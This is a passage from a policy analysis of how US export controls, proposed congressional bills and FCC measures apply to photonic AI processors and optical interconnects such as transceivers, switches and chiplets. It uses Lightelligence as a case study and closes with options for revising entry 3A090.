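| 3A991.p.2 | 150 | 1.2 | Yes |
| H20 requirement, 2025 | The H20's, or 900 | 7.2 | Apparently |
| GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH | 1,100 | 8.8 | Yes, for data-centre chips with a digital processing unit |

### What the bills would do to chips with optical links

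Neither bill defines "interconnect bandwidth", although both refer to 3A090 to define TPP and performance density. Reaching the threshold takes exactly eleven 400-gigabit ports if the term means both directions added, as in BIS's tests, or twenty-two if it means one direction. Optical suppliers usually advertise the one-way figure, so a company could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The bills would make it simpler to classify a photonic processor with digital logic and fast optical ports. With 1,100 gigabytes a second of interconnect bandwidth, the chip would qualify whatever its TPP, so nobody would have to decide whether the optics count, how many operations they perform or what bit length to assign those operations. A processor with slower links would qualify through the combined limit if it had enough memory bandwidth, for example with 600 gigabytes a second of links and 1,100 of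 DRAM, for a total of 1,700.

An optical core with no digital logic would be outside these thresholds, and is probably outside 3A090 too. But both bills also cover any product that is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to one classified under 3A090. A photonic chip that does the same matrix work as a controlled GPU at a similar speed could therefore be covered, whether or not it is digital. This clause would come closer to covering analog processors than anything BIS has written since it deleted the analog paragraph. But it is vague, and companies would have little guidance on how similar a product must be to be covered.

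The bills could have their largest unintended effect on pure interconnects. They would not cover a chip that contains only lasers, modulators and detectors, because it has no digital processing unit. Many optical transceivers, however, also contain a digital signal processor, which cleans up the received signal and performs multiply-accumulates. This hardly matters under 3A090, because the TPP would be tiny. It could matter a great deal under the bills, since a transceiver or switch chip with a digital processing unit and 1,100 gigabytes a second of links would meet the definition with almost no computing power. The exclusion for products not meant for data centres would not exempt these chips, and the AI OVERWATCH Act's exclusion for CPUs and other microprocessors does not clearly include a signal processor or a switch.

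The sponsors almost certainly had AI processors in mind, and BIS could interpret "digital processing unit" narrowly enough to exclude networking chips. A narrow interpretation would also help some photonic processors, whose digital parts do little more than convert, scale and store numbers.

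## How optical interconnect products are classified

An optical interconnect's status under US export rules depends mostly on the form in which it ships, because it doesn't perform matrix multiplication. The same kinds of modulators and detectors can ship in a plug-in module, a network switch or the package of an AI processor. A plug-in module usually needs no licence for China, while optics in a controlled processor's package need the same licence as the processor.

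### Five products and their bandwidths

A pluggable transceiver is a metal-cased module, about as long as a finger, that slides into a socket on a switch or server. It turns outgoing bits into light and incoming light back into bits. A 1.6-terabit module has eight lanes, each of which sends one of four brightness levels about 106 billion times a second. Each level stands for two bits, so a lane carries about 212 gigabits a second. User data takes up 200 of those gigabits, and error correction takes up most of the rest.

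Co-packaged optics do the same job inside the package of a switch chip, so the electrical signal no longer has to cross a circuit board. Nvidia's Quantum-X Photonics switch, announced in March 2025, has 144 ports of 800 gigabits each. *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Nvidia's design has five times the energy efficiency of pluggable modules. As a compromise, near-packaged optics sit in a separate package on the board next to the chip. According to the same article, Google ordered 12 million near-packaged modules in April 2026 for clusters of its own AI chips.

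An optical input-output chiplet is a small die that shares a package with a processor and gives it optical ports. Ayar Labs advertises a bandwidth of 8 terabits a second for its TeraPHY chiplet. A photonic interposer is a much larger component that sits beneath several chips. Waveguides inside it carry data between the chips and out to fibres at the edge. Lightmatter states a total bandwidth of 114 terabits a second for its Passage M1000 interposer.

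An optical circuit switch uses tiny mirrors to send light from any incoming fibre to any outgoing one. It does not convert the light into electricity and has no data rate of its own. Lumentum's R300, for instance, has 300 inputs and 300 outputs and would carry 1.6-terabit signals as easily as slower ones.

| Product | Example | Maker's figure | Gigabytes a second, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
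| Pluggable transceiver | 1.6-terabit module | 1.6 terabits each way | 400 |
| Co-packaged optics | Nvidia Quantum-X Photonics | 115.2 terabits each way | 28,800 |
| Optical chiplet | Ayar Labs TeraPHY | 8 terabits | 1,000, if 8 is the total |
| Photonic interposer | Lightmatter Passage M1000 | 114 terabits in total | 14,250 |
| Optical circuit switch | Lumentum R300 | 300 × 300 ports | Depends on the transceivers |

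Optical interconnect products do not multiply numbers for their users, so their optics have a TPP of zero at any bandwidth. The digital electronics that clean up the signal complicate the classification.

### The signal processor in a transceiver

At 106 billion symbols a second, each symbol spreads into its neighbours on the way. A digital filter in the receiver corrects this with a weighted sum of recent samples. Suppose the four brightness levels stand for −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the link adds a fifth of each symbol to the next one. If the transmitter sends 3, −1 and 1, the receiver measures 3, −0.4 and 0.8. To recover the last symbol, the filter multiplies the newest sample by 1, the one before it by −0.2 and the oldest by 0.04. The sum is 0.8 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 1, the value the transmitter sent.

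Engineers call each weight a tap, and each tap requires one multiply-accumulate (MAC) per symbol. Eight lanes, each with 30 taps and running at 106 billion symbols a second, need 8 × 0.106 × 30 = 25.4 trillion MACs a second. With 8-bit samples and weights, the TPP is 2 × 25.4 × 8 = 407. By this measure, a part designed to clean up bits does about six times as much arithmetic as Lightelligence's PACE.

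The wording of 3A090 supports counting these operations. The filter is a digital circuit, the product is for data centres, and each tap calculates D = A × B + C, with a sample as A and a weight as B. BIS did not exempt multipliers that the buyer cannot program. However, the owner of a transceiver cannot load a matrix into the filter or read out the products, because the chip automatically adjusts the weights to suit the link. One could reasonably call this arithmetic incidental, but the formula has no exception for incidental operations.

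The answer can matter for larger chips, but it makes no difference for a transceiver, since 407 is about a quarter of the 1,600 threshold. The module also has filters on its electrical side, facing the switch. If those are equally long, the total doubles to about 814, which is about half the threshold.

| Chip | Lanes with filters | Taps | MacTOPS | TPP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transceiver, optical side only | 8 | 30 | 25.4 | 407 |
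| Transceiver, both sides | 16 | 30 | 50.9 | 814 |
| Hypothetical 6.4-terabit signal processor | 32 | 30 | 102 | 1,628 |
| 102.4-terabit switch chip | 512 | 5 | 271 | 4,342 |
| The same, with longer filters | 512 | 30 | 1,628 | 26,051 |

A signal processor with 32 lanes would exceed a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,600. Its performance density would put it in 3A090.a unless it had more than 275 square millimetres of silicon with non-planar transistors. A switch chip with 512 lanes would exceed a TPP of 4,800 with only six taps per lane. With 30 taps per lane, its TPP would be higher than an Nvidia H100's, although it could not be used to train a model.

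A transceiver's TPP also depends on where the designer puts the filters. Linear modules save power by leaving out the signal processor and relying on the filters in the switch chip, which reduces their TPP to nearly zero.

### What BIS said about telecommunications equipment

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) almost certainly does not want to control switch chips in this way. In 2023, it said it had not meant the controls for telecommunications equipment or parts designed for such equipment. It was answering a commenter who had asked about a router or switch component that met the technical limits of 3A090 but would otherwise belong in Category 5, the part of the control list for telecommunications and information security.

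BIS's explanation, however, concerns finished equipment. Entry 4A090 is in Category 4, which covers computers, and BIS "would not classify a router or switch in Category 4". A switch is therefore not subject to 4A090 even if it meets the entry's technical limits. But the commenter had asked about a component, and 3A090 is in Category 3, which covers electronics. The same reasoning does not exclude a switch chip from 3A090, because a chip can be an integrated circuit without being a computer. For the chip alone, the exporter has only BIS's statement of its intent.

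That statement is good evidence of how BIS would rule, but it is not part of the control list, and it comes just before the mistaken answer about the transfer-rate condition. Relying on the preamble alone is therefore risky for a company with a fast switch chip. The safer argument is that a filter that corrects a signal is not a "processing unit" under 3A090. This reading would also match BIS's stated intention.

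The scope of "telecommunications equipment" is also unclear. An Ethernet switch that carries internet traffic qualifies, but a switch chip that only joins the GPUs in one rack is harder to describe that way. Some of Nvidia's switches also calculate on the data in transit, adding the partial results of many GPUs so that each GPU receives only the total. Nvidia rates its Quantum-X800 switch at 14.4 trillion such operations a second. These additions are not MACs because they involve no multiplication, and even if BIS counted them all at 16 bits, they would add only about 230 to the switch's TPP.

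BIS gave a similar answer about appliances, such as machines for network security or DNA sequencing. Only general-purpose computers can fall under 4A090. The exporter has to determine the equipment's category before considering whether it contains a 3A090 chip, so putting a powerful chip in a network appliance does not make it a computer.

### Optics in a processor package or a server

An optical chiplet on its own has almost no total processing performance (TPP). Once its buyer packages it with a processor that has a TPP of 6,000, the two count as one integrated circuit, which falls under 3A090.a because of the processor. The optics add nothing to the TPP, but nobody can ship them separately any more, so they need the processor's licence.

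A photonic interposer can bring a product under 3A090 even when none of the processors on it would need a licence separately. Suppose four data-centre processors have a TPP of 1,500 each. As separate chips joined by pluggable transceivers, all four are below every threshold in 3A090. If a manufacturer mounts them on one interposer in one package, the integrated circuit has a TPP of 6,000 and falls under 3A090.a, although the processors do the same arithmetic. With near-packaged optics, they would again count as four chips, because the processors and the optics each have their own packages and connect only on the circuit board.

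Adding optics can also lower a processor's performance density, even when it makes the links faster. A processor with a TPP of 4,000 and 650 square millimetres of non-planar logic has a density of 6.15, so it falls under 3A090.a. Adding a planar photonic chiplet leaves the density unchanged. But if the link electronics sit on a separate 50-square-millimetre die with non-planar transistors, and BIS accepts it as a logic die, the area rises to 700 square millimetres and the density drops to 5.71, which moves the package to 3A090.b.

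A server falls under 4A090 if it contains even one 3A090 chip. A commenter asked BIS to exempt computers with a single such chip, as long as nobody had installed it to evade the licence requirement. BIS refused because it wanted to stop exporters from using larger products to get around the chip control. A server with one 3A090 processor and sixteen transceivers therefore falls under 4A090, along with everything installed in it. If the supplier ships the transceivers separately as spare parts, each has its own classification. A rack of optical switches without a controlled processor does not fall under 4A090.

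### The entries that apply instead

Most optical interconnects outside 3A090 and 4A090 fall into lower tiers, although two entries could require a licence for China on national-security grounds. BIS has used much of the wording of those entries for years. The 12 August edition of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026) predates the November rule, so the latest wording may differ.

| Entry | Main test | Likeliest optical product |
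|---|---|---|
| 3A991.p | 8 trillion operations a second, or links of 150 gigabytes a second | Signal processor or optical chiplet sold on its own |
| 5A991 | Telecommunications equipment outside the stricter 5A001 | Pluggable transceiver, switch |
| 4A003.g | Equipment for combining computers, with links above 2 gigabytes a second | Link made only for AI clusters |
| 3A001.i | Fast modulators for analog signals | Separate modulator |

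The transceiver's signal processor meets both alternative tests in 3A991.p. It performs 25.4 trillion multiply-accumulates (MACs) a second, or about 51 trillion operations, and a 1.6-terabit-per-second link carries 400 gigabytes a second, counting both directions.

For a slower chip, the classification can depend on how an exporter counts data that passes through. A 400-gigabit signal processor carries 50 gigabytes a second from the switch to the fibre and another 50 in the other direction. Counting only the fibre side gives 100 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 150, while counting both sides gives 200. BIS refers to "all inputs and outputs", which supports the higher figure, although this counts each byte twice.

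A complete pluggable module fits better under 5A991 than under 3A991.p, because 3A991.p covers integrated circuits and the module is a small circuit board in a case. The lower-tier telecommunications entry, 5A991, covers fast digital transmission equipment, including equipment that uses lasers. The stricter entry, 5A001, covers more specialised equipment, such as certain radio and underwater systems. Both 3A991.p and 5A991 carry only anti-terrorism controls, so choosing the wrong one seldom affects a sale to China.

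Encryption complicates the classification of switches and some transceivers. BIS warned in its 2023 answer that Category 5 Part 2, which covers encryption, might apply to routers and switches. That year, BIS also added .z paragraphs like 3A001.z to encryption entries, so a switch chip that encrypts data would raise the same problem as the filters.

Entry 4A003.g, which matters more for AI clusters, covers equipment "specially designed" to aggregate the performance of digital computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes a second in one direction. This threshold equals 16 gigabits a second, and an 800-gigabit port carries 50 times as much. Nearly all modern links exceed it, so a product's classification depends on what it was designed for and on a note that exempts several kinds of equipment.

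An ordinary Ethernet transceiver can connect storage, office servers or GPUs, so it is hard to describe as specially designed for combining computers. That description fits a link with a private protocol that only joins racks of AI processors much better. The note exempts internal connections such as backplanes, which probably covers an optical chiplet that links processors inside one machine. But a manufacturer could argue that links between racks are also internal when they make many servers behave as one computer. The note also exempts passive equipment. The mirrors of an optical circuit switch do not amplify or read the signal, which is an argument for calling the switch passive, but it needs motors and electronics to move the mirrors.

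Some of the components fall under paragraph 3A001.i, which a correction in the Federal Register (2020) describes as covering intensity, amplitude or phase modulators "designed for analog signals". The paragraph covers those that work at 20 gigahertz or more if they have an optical loss of no more than 3 decibels (half the light) and a driving voltage below 3.3 volts when measured at 1 gigahertz or less. Good lithium niobate modulators can meet these criteria.

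The word "analog" clearly separates photonic processors from optical interconnects. A transceiver's modulator switches between four levels that stand for bits, so its signal is digital, while a modulator in a photonic processor has to reproduce many levels accurately. The same modulator may suit both uses, in which case its classification depends on the maker's design documents and datasheet. This applies to modulators shipped separately; when a modulator is part of a larger chip, the exporter normally classifies the chip.

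A photonic interconnect chip probably falls outside 3A001.a.6, the entry for optical circuits that process signals. BIS uses "signal processing" for operations such as filtering, correlation and Fourier transforms, whereas an interconnect chip delivers bits unchanged. Many interconnect chips also lack the on-chip laser that the entry requires.

Even a transceiver in the lowest tier can need a licence if the exporter knows it will go into a supercomputer in China. A cluster of thousands of GPUs can qualify as a supercomputer, so the restriction may cover optics ordered for it.

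### The planned US ban on Chinese transceivers

The US government has recently been more concerned about imports of optical modules than about exports. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026). The August report cites four unnamed people, who said that the ban was meant to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, planting malware or disrupting data centres, and that the FCC might still change or abandon it.

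The FCC had adopted a related measure two weeks earlier, and much of the press confused the two. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), adopted on 22 July, deals with components from companies on the FCC's Covered List, a register of equipment and services that the agency considers a security risk. If the FCC would refuse to authorise a type of device made by one of these companies, it will now also refuse that type of device from another manufacturer that uses the company's "logic-bearing" hardware. The rule would likely apply to a transceiver with a Huawei signal processor.

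The FCC's threshold for digital hardware is 9,000 timing pulses a second. A 1.6-terabit transceiver exceeds it about 12 million times over, and even a very slow transceiver would exceed it. The FCC chose 9 kilohertz because it does not regulate radio interference at lower frequencies, and the figure is unrelated to computing power. The agency's security argument is that a chip with hidden functions could use its access to copy, redirect or block data, and that antivirus software would probably not detect it. Two commenters, one of them a group of scholars at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, named optical transceivers among the risky components.

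The July order does not ban Chinese transceivers as such. The FCC considered a broader ban on components from any company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, but declined to adopt it for lack of evidence in its record. The FCC could still issue the draft import ban, which is a separate measure, although when the government published the order in September, headlines such as *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) suggested that the danger to Chinese suppliers had passed. *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026) likewise reported from South Korea that the final rule had left transceivers out.

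Arnold & Porter's *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) expects the FCC to impose any transceiver ban by adding equipment to its Covered List based on where it was produced, as it did for drones in December 2025 and routers in March 2026. The law firm also notes that in June the Defense Department put at least one major transceiver maker on its list of Chinese military companies, which restricts military contracts but does not by itself stop imports. No transceiver ban had been announced in public reports by early December 2026.

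The effect of a ban would depend on its terms. The research firm TrendForce, in an article on I-Connect007, lists three open questions: what counts as a "new model", what makes a manufacturer Chinese, and whether buyers would get a transition period. Large Chinese suppliers have expanded in Thailand and Malaysia since 2024, and 华尔街见闻 reports that their plants outside China could supply the whole US market by 2025. A ban based on the place of production might therefore miss most of the modules it was meant to stop. A ban based on the manufacturer's nationality would be stricter but harder to apply to companies with mixed ownership, such as a Singapore optical module joint venture in which a Chinese supplier's subsidiary holds 35%.

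American buyers would find Chinese modules difficult to replace. 권 cites an estimate by Counterpoint Research that Chinese companies supplied about two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers in 2025. Many of the signal processors in these modules come from the American companies Marvell and Broadcom. A US chip in the lowest export tier can go to China without a licence, but a ban could stop it from returning to the US in a finished module.

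### China's control on indium phosphide

Under China's own export controls, exporters have needed a licence to ship indium phosphide since 4 February 2025. The same measure covers certain products of tungsten, tellurium, bismuth and molybdenum. Indium phosphide is a semiconductor that, unlike silicon, emits light efficiently. An article in 华尔街见闻 explains that manufacturers use it for the lasers and detectors in 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules, and presents China's supply of it as a counterweight to American restrictions.

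Under a licence requirement, China can delay or refuse shipments without imposing an embargo. The requirement also affects more kinds of product than a ban on pluggable modules would, because co-packaged optics, chiplets, interposers and photonic processors all need a light source. Of the five interconnect products, only the optical circuit switch can carry data without its own laser, and the transceivers at either end still need one.

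| Measure | Trade it restricts | What decides | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| US control 3A090 | Exports of AI chips | TPP and performance density | Limit China's computing power |
| FCC component order | New devices for the US market | Who made the digital parts | Prevent spying and sabotage |
| Draft US transceiver ban | Imports of new Chinese models | Chinese origin, still undefined | Prevent spying and sabotage |
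| China's indium phosphide control | Exports of the material | Whether the item is on the list | Officially national security and non-proliferation |

The chip controls treat faster products as riskier because the concern is what the buyer will do with them. The FCC is concerned about risk to the buyer, and an old 100-gigabit module with hidden malware could be as dangerous as a new 1.6-terabit one. China's control applies to the material for the lasers rather than the finished product, and it lets Beijing influence who gets that material, whether the lasers are used in a telephone network or an AI cluster.

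## What photonic chips are used for in 2026 and what their coverage would change

The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimates that the Chinese market for optical links inside AI computing clusters was worth about 5.7 billion yuan in 2025, roughly 90 times the market for photonic processors. Lightelligence, which cites these estimates in its listing document, began as a processor company and now earns most of its money from links. It is the best-documented company in the field because it had to publish its accounts, customers and legal risks before it could sell shares in Hong Kong.

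### What Lightelligence sells

Lightelligence, formally Shanghai Xizhi Technology, listed in Hong Kong on 28 April 2026. *Lightelligence jumps 383% on Hong Kong debut* (Li, 2026) puts the net proceeds at HK$2.38 billion and the company's closing value that day at HK$81.5 billion. *China's Xizhi Tech Pops in Hong Kong Trading Debut* (Jin) gives that value as US$10.4 billion and the company's 2025 revenue as US$15.6 million. The company received 191.7 million yuan in government grants in 2025, more than its revenue of 106.4 million yuan.

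| Period | Optical interconnect | Optical computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 84 million yuan (79%) | About 22 million yuan (21%) |
| First half of 2026 | 60.7 million yuan (76%) | 19.1 million yuan (24%) |

The 2025 split comes from an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). KrASIA's *Lightelligence nears Hong Kong IPO with optical AI infrastructure push* gives 75.6 million yuan for the company's largest group of interconnect products, which is consistent with that split. The 2026 figures are from Shanghai Xizhi Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

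Most of the interconnect revenue comes from "scale-up" products, which join GPUs so closely that software can treat them as one large processor. The company describes the newest, LightSphere X, in *業務* ("Business"), a chapter of its draft listing document. A conventional optical circuit switch is one large box, so a fault can affect every GPU connected to it. LightSphere X divides the switching among small silicon chips in optical modules near the GPUs. If a GPU fails, the switches can connect a spare within milliseconds.

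By spring 2026 the company had installed these links in three clusters of a thousand or more GPUs, and in July it announced another with several thousand. It counted 44 customers at the end of 2025, but the draft's *風險因素* ("Risk factors") chapter reports that the largest accounted for 40.6% of that year's revenue and the top five for 78.9%.

The processors are used for much less. Lightelligence supplied Gazelle, an evaluation kit with a 2 × 8 optical matrix, to a student chip-design contest in 2026. The company says PACE 2, the 128 × 128 processor, can run the image model ResNet-50 and the language model Llama 2. But PACE 2's first long-running application is the access-control system at the company's offices, which is a light workload because the company had 249 employees at the end of June. Lightelligence plans to use PACE 2 next for the AI models that assist its chip designers.

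Lightelligence has higher hopes for PACE 3, which has a 256 × 256 matrix. It is meant for decoding, when a language model produces its answer one piece at a time and delays are most noticeable. By August 2026 the optical chip had come back from the factory, but the company still had to test the complete system.

Forecasts for photonic processors vary widely. Li cites Frost & Sullivan's estimate that they held less than 0.5% of China's AI inference chip market in 2025 and will hold 20% by 2040. Lightelligence's founder, Shen Yichen, told Jin that optical chips would take 30% to 50% of the data-centre market within five years. His company was more cautious in its listing document, where it predicted that optical and electronic computing would coexist on a large scale only after about 2035.

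### Huawei's links and the Shanghai laboratory

Huawei had 98.4% of China's scale-up optical interconnect market in 2025 and Lightelligence had 1.4%, according to Frost & Sullivan figures summarized by Caixin. Among independent suppliers, Lightelligence had 88.3% of sales. These figures are compatible because Huawei makes complete AI clusters, while Lightelligence sells links for other companies' GPUs. Huawei's share is therefore probably mostly links inside its own systems, which customers buy together with the processors.

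The size of Huawei's share matters more for US policy than its exact composition. Huawei already supplies nearly all the optical links that connect Chinese GPUs into one machine, and the next-largest supplier is also Chinese.

China is also investing in photonic processors. The Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems opened at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs*, dates the opening to 11 June and describes the laboratory as a joint effort with Lightelligence. Jiang (2026), in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*, gives the date as 10 June. The laboratory will work on chip designs, optical components, algorithms and commercial uses.

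Its director, Zou Weiwen, called photonic computing "an important pathway for achieving breakthroughs in computing power". But according to Jiang's article, he also said that researchers must overcome fundamental scientific challenges before the chips can reach their theoretical performance. This matters for export control because BIS scores a chip by its theoretical peak performance, so a photonic processor could cross a threshold years before it was useful for training a model.

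### What classification changes for a Chinese designer

Lightelligence states in *風險因素* ("Risk Factors") that its current business needs no US export licence. It bases this on an opinion from its sanctions lawyers, Hogan Lovells, who relied on information from the company. The chips it designs fall under EAR99, 3A991 and 4A994. EAR99 is the catch-all class for goods not on the control list, and 4A994 is a lower-tier entry for computers.

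This claim is narrower than a claim to be outside US export controls. Lightelligence uses some American chip-design software and warns that new restrictions on that software could disrupt its work. The company doesn't explain which chip belongs in which class, or whether it counted the optics when it classified them. Whether it counted them makes no difference for PACE and PACE 2, which score far below 1,600 even with the optics included.

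A chip that met the parameters of 3A090 would be much harder to make abroad. The designer has to send production files to the foundry, and the foundry has to send the finished chips back. Under the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, both transfers can require a US licence. The rule can cover the chips because the foundry uses American tools, and it can cover the files if a company headquartered in China created them with American software.

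An advanced logic chip is presumed to be in 3A090.a. A statement from an approved or authorised designer overcomes that presumption, but a company headquartered in China cannot become either kind of designer, so it could not reassure the foundry by itself. The presumption doesn't apply to older planar processes, so a 28-nanometre control chip like PACE's would avoid it.

Lightelligence lost access to a foundry even without such a chip. Its main foundry for certain projects was a company it calls "Supplier F", and it began looking for alternatives in April 2023. Supplier F completed the last production run for PACE 2 in June 2024. By March 2025 Lightelligence had decided to move later projects to foundries in mainland China, citing circumstances in shipping the PACE 2 wafers that it doesn't explain. The United States had told some chip factories in November 2024 to stop supplying certain advanced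 chips to Chinese customers, and BIS introduced its presumption two months later. The foundry, or someone else in the supply chain, may simply have become more cautious.

Classification can also affect buyers of Chinese chips. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance on applying its General Prohibition 10 to Chinese chips that meet the parameters of 3A090. The rule forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, finance or service an item that they know is connected with an export violation. BIS warned that companies had probably made such chips in violation of its rules, and named three of Huawei's Ascend processors. Before using one, a buyer should check that BIS authorised the transfer of both the production files and the finished chip. BIS said it would not take action against people who obtained a chip solely to analyse its capabilities.

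If a Chinese photonic processor met the parameters, a bank that financed it or a data centre in Malaysia that installed it could therefore face US penalties. Either would have to judge whether the optics count towards TPP, despite knowing much less about the chip than its designer does. BIS has few means of enforcing the guidance inside China, where Lightelligence earned nearly all of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The company did sell one of its scale-up products mainly to overseas customers.

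Coverage would also affect investors. The US Treasury requires Americans to report some investments in Chinese chip designers and prohibits others. Lightelligence says investments in it only have to be reported, because its chips do not reach the performance parameters for a prohibition. For most chips, the Treasury takes those parameters from 3A090.a, so a more powerful successor to PACE 3 could make investments in the company prohibited. As with 3A001.z, it is unclear whether "performance parameters" include the requirement for a digital processing unit or only the numerical thresholds.

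Coverage would affect Lightelligence less now than before its listing, because the Treasury lets Americans buy publicly traded shares if they gain no unusual rights. The American asset manager BlackRock was among the investors who committed to buy shares in the offering (魏, 2026, *站在光里”的一级投资人*). Coverage would affect a private photonics start-up in China much more.

### Whether to cover photonic processors now

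The best argument for acting now is that a clear rule would stop hardly any current trade, because almost no photonic processor on sale comes near a TPP of 1,600. BIS would also avoid having to decide, under pressure, how to treat a chip that customers had already ordered in large numbers. Companies would know the limits before spending years on a design.

BIS may have little time to act. Each new PACE processor has had four times as many optical weights as the last. At 1 GHz and 8 bits, PACE 3 would score about 1,050, so another quadrupling would take the score far above the 1,600 threshold. Raising PACE 3's clock to 1.53 GHz would also reach it. Progress may well be slower, but BIS needed a year to correct the problems in its 2022 rule, and Lightelligence is only one or two generations from the threshold.

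Photonic processors could also weaken US restrictions on China's access to the equipment for making the most advanced transistors. Optical multipliers depend much less on small transistors than GPUs do, so if they became useful for AI, China could make them on production lines it already has.

That argument is weaker than it seems, because an export rule cannot stop a Chinese foundry from making a Chinese design for a Chinese customer. Covering photonic processors would mainly stop foreign companies such as Lightmatter from selling to China and Chinese designers from using foreign foundries. Both restrictions would matter if foreign designs or foundries were much better. Lightelligence has already moved its new projects to mainland foundries, and no foreign company has reported large sales of photonic processors to China.

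The case for waiting is that the market for photonic processors is still small. Frost & Sullivan estimates the Chinese market for optical computing products at 63.7 million yuan (about US$9 million) in 2025. Some of that money went to evaluation kits and research, and the total would buy very few GPU servers. Controlling such a small market would have little security benefit, and the agency's specialists could work instead on chips that people use to train models.

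Waiting would also let BIS see which designs succeed. A rule written around interferometer meshes in 2026 might not suit the chips of 2030, and a broad rule could affect products that have nothing to do with AI. BIS's 2022 definition included any unit with an input and an output, so companies making optical sensors or signal filters had to work out a score for their products, even though nearly all of them fell below the threshold of 4,800.

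These objections apply more to vague wording than to coverage itself. BIS could clarify how it counts optical operations without adding a new product category, and most companies would then no longer have to interpret the current text themselves. This would improve security only slightly for now, but it would also impose little burden. A broad new control on photonics is much harder to justify on the evidence available in 2026.

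### Whether to control the links first

People who favour starting with interconnects can cite Lightelligence's own founder, Shen. He told Xu, in *Lightelligence jumps on Hong Kong debut as investors eye optical computing*, that matching Nvidia's NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, could take more than 500 Chinese GPUs in a single cluster, or about seven for each Nvidia GPU. The Chinese GPUs could replace the rack only if they exchanged data quickly enough to work together, so he expects customers to need optical links.

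TPP does not capture the combined performance of linked processors. If a buyer joins 500 processors with a TPP of 1,500 each, none of them falls under 3A090, but together they have a TPP of 750,000, about as much as 156 chips at the 4,800 threshold. Lightelligence designed LightSphere X for clusters of more than 500 GPUs working as one unit.

Better links also get more work out of each chip. The company reports that its products raised the share of a cluster's theoretical performance that customers actually use by more than 50% on average. If the share rose from 30% to 45%, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would do as much work as 1,500 did before, without anyone importing or making another chip. The figure is the company's own, and the gain must depend heavily on how poor the previous links were. Still, even half that improvement would help a Chinese AI company more in 2026 than any photonic processor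 on sale.

The United States, however, has little to withhold. Huawei and Lightelligence together supply almost the whole Chinese market for these links, and China has optical companies far larger than Lightelligence. One of them, Accelink, had revenue of 6.61 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 (张, 2026, *光迅科技上半年净利润大增56%，AI需求驱动光器件景气持续*). That is over 100 times what Lightelligence earned from interconnects in the same period, though Accelink also sells optical devices for other purposes.

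The US and China sell optical links to each other. Caproasia's *Crealights Technology* describes another Chinese manufacturer as an important supplier to large internet companies in China and North America. A US ban on exporting links to China would stop few sales, and China could respond by restricting the modules, lasers or materials that American data centres need.

Advocates of a control could propose targeting the American signal processors in many Chinese transceivers instead of the modules, because the processors are harder to replace than a laser or a metal case. A ban on them would hurt Chinese suppliers for a while, but it would also give those suppliers another reason to adopt designs without signal processors. Lightelligence's current scale-up links are linear modules, which have no signal processor, and neither do the near-packaged optics it is developing. The switching chips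 in LightSphere X are made with mature manufacturing processes.

On this evidence, a general control on optical links would do more harm than good. Limiting the link speed of the processors that American companies export, as Congress has proposed, is more practical because better cables cannot undo the limit. It would affect Nvidia's products for China but not Huawei's.

### Two ways to write photonics into 3A090

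If BIS decides to cover photonic processors explicitly, it could restore the analog paragraph from 2022 or add a note on how to count hybrid chips. Restoring the paragraph would be quick, since the text exists and companies had a year to get used to it. It would also cover optical cores with no digital logic, which a note on hybrid chips would leave out. BIS could use its fixed factor of 8 to score vision chips whose inputs were never digital.

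The main problem is that the old counting method scores an optical array about twice as high as a digital chip that does the same 8-bit arithmetic. The table counts only the optics and assumes a 1 GHz clock throughout, which Lightelligence has not confirmed for PACE 3.

| Optical array | Restored 2022 method | Current TPP formula at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| PACE, 64 × 64 | 131 | 66 |
| PACE 2, 128 × 128 | 523 | 262 |
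| PACE 3, 256 × 256 | 2,095 | 1,049 |
| Hypothetical successor, 512 × 512 | 8,385 | 4,194 |

The choice of method would matter as early as PACE 3. If BIS kept the 2022 threshold of 4,800, the chip would be outside the control under either method. If BIS combined the old method with the present lower thresholds, PACE 3 would exceed 1,600, and its classification would depend on its performance density, which is undefined for a package with only planar electronics.

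A note on hybrid chips could avoid the double counting by using the current formula for the whole circuit. To be useful, it would have to settle four points:

- Multiply-accumulates count towards TPP whether the chip performs them electronically or with light.
- An optical array performs one multiply-accumulate per weight of the user's matrix for each list of inputs, regardless of how many components it contains.
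- The bit length is that of the longest number the user can supply to the multiplication, with a fixed value of 8 if the inputs are analog from the start.
- A chip with no non-planar logic has a stated performance density, or a separate TPP threshold that replaces the density test.

The second approach is better for the processors that companies make, because all the leading designs include digital electronics. It treats light and electricity equally and needs no definition of photonics. It would not cover the bare optical core, but BIS could fix that by deleting "digital" from the opening words of 3A090.a and .b, and a laser or a modulator would still score zero.

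The note would also be a good place to deal with transceivers and switches. Excluding arithmetic that only corrects the signals a chip sends or receives would free these networking parts. A broader exclusion, for any multiplication whose weights the user cannot choose, would also cover the filters that clean up a signal, but it would release digital chips with a complete language model wired permanently into their circuits. Such chips could do a great deal of AI work.
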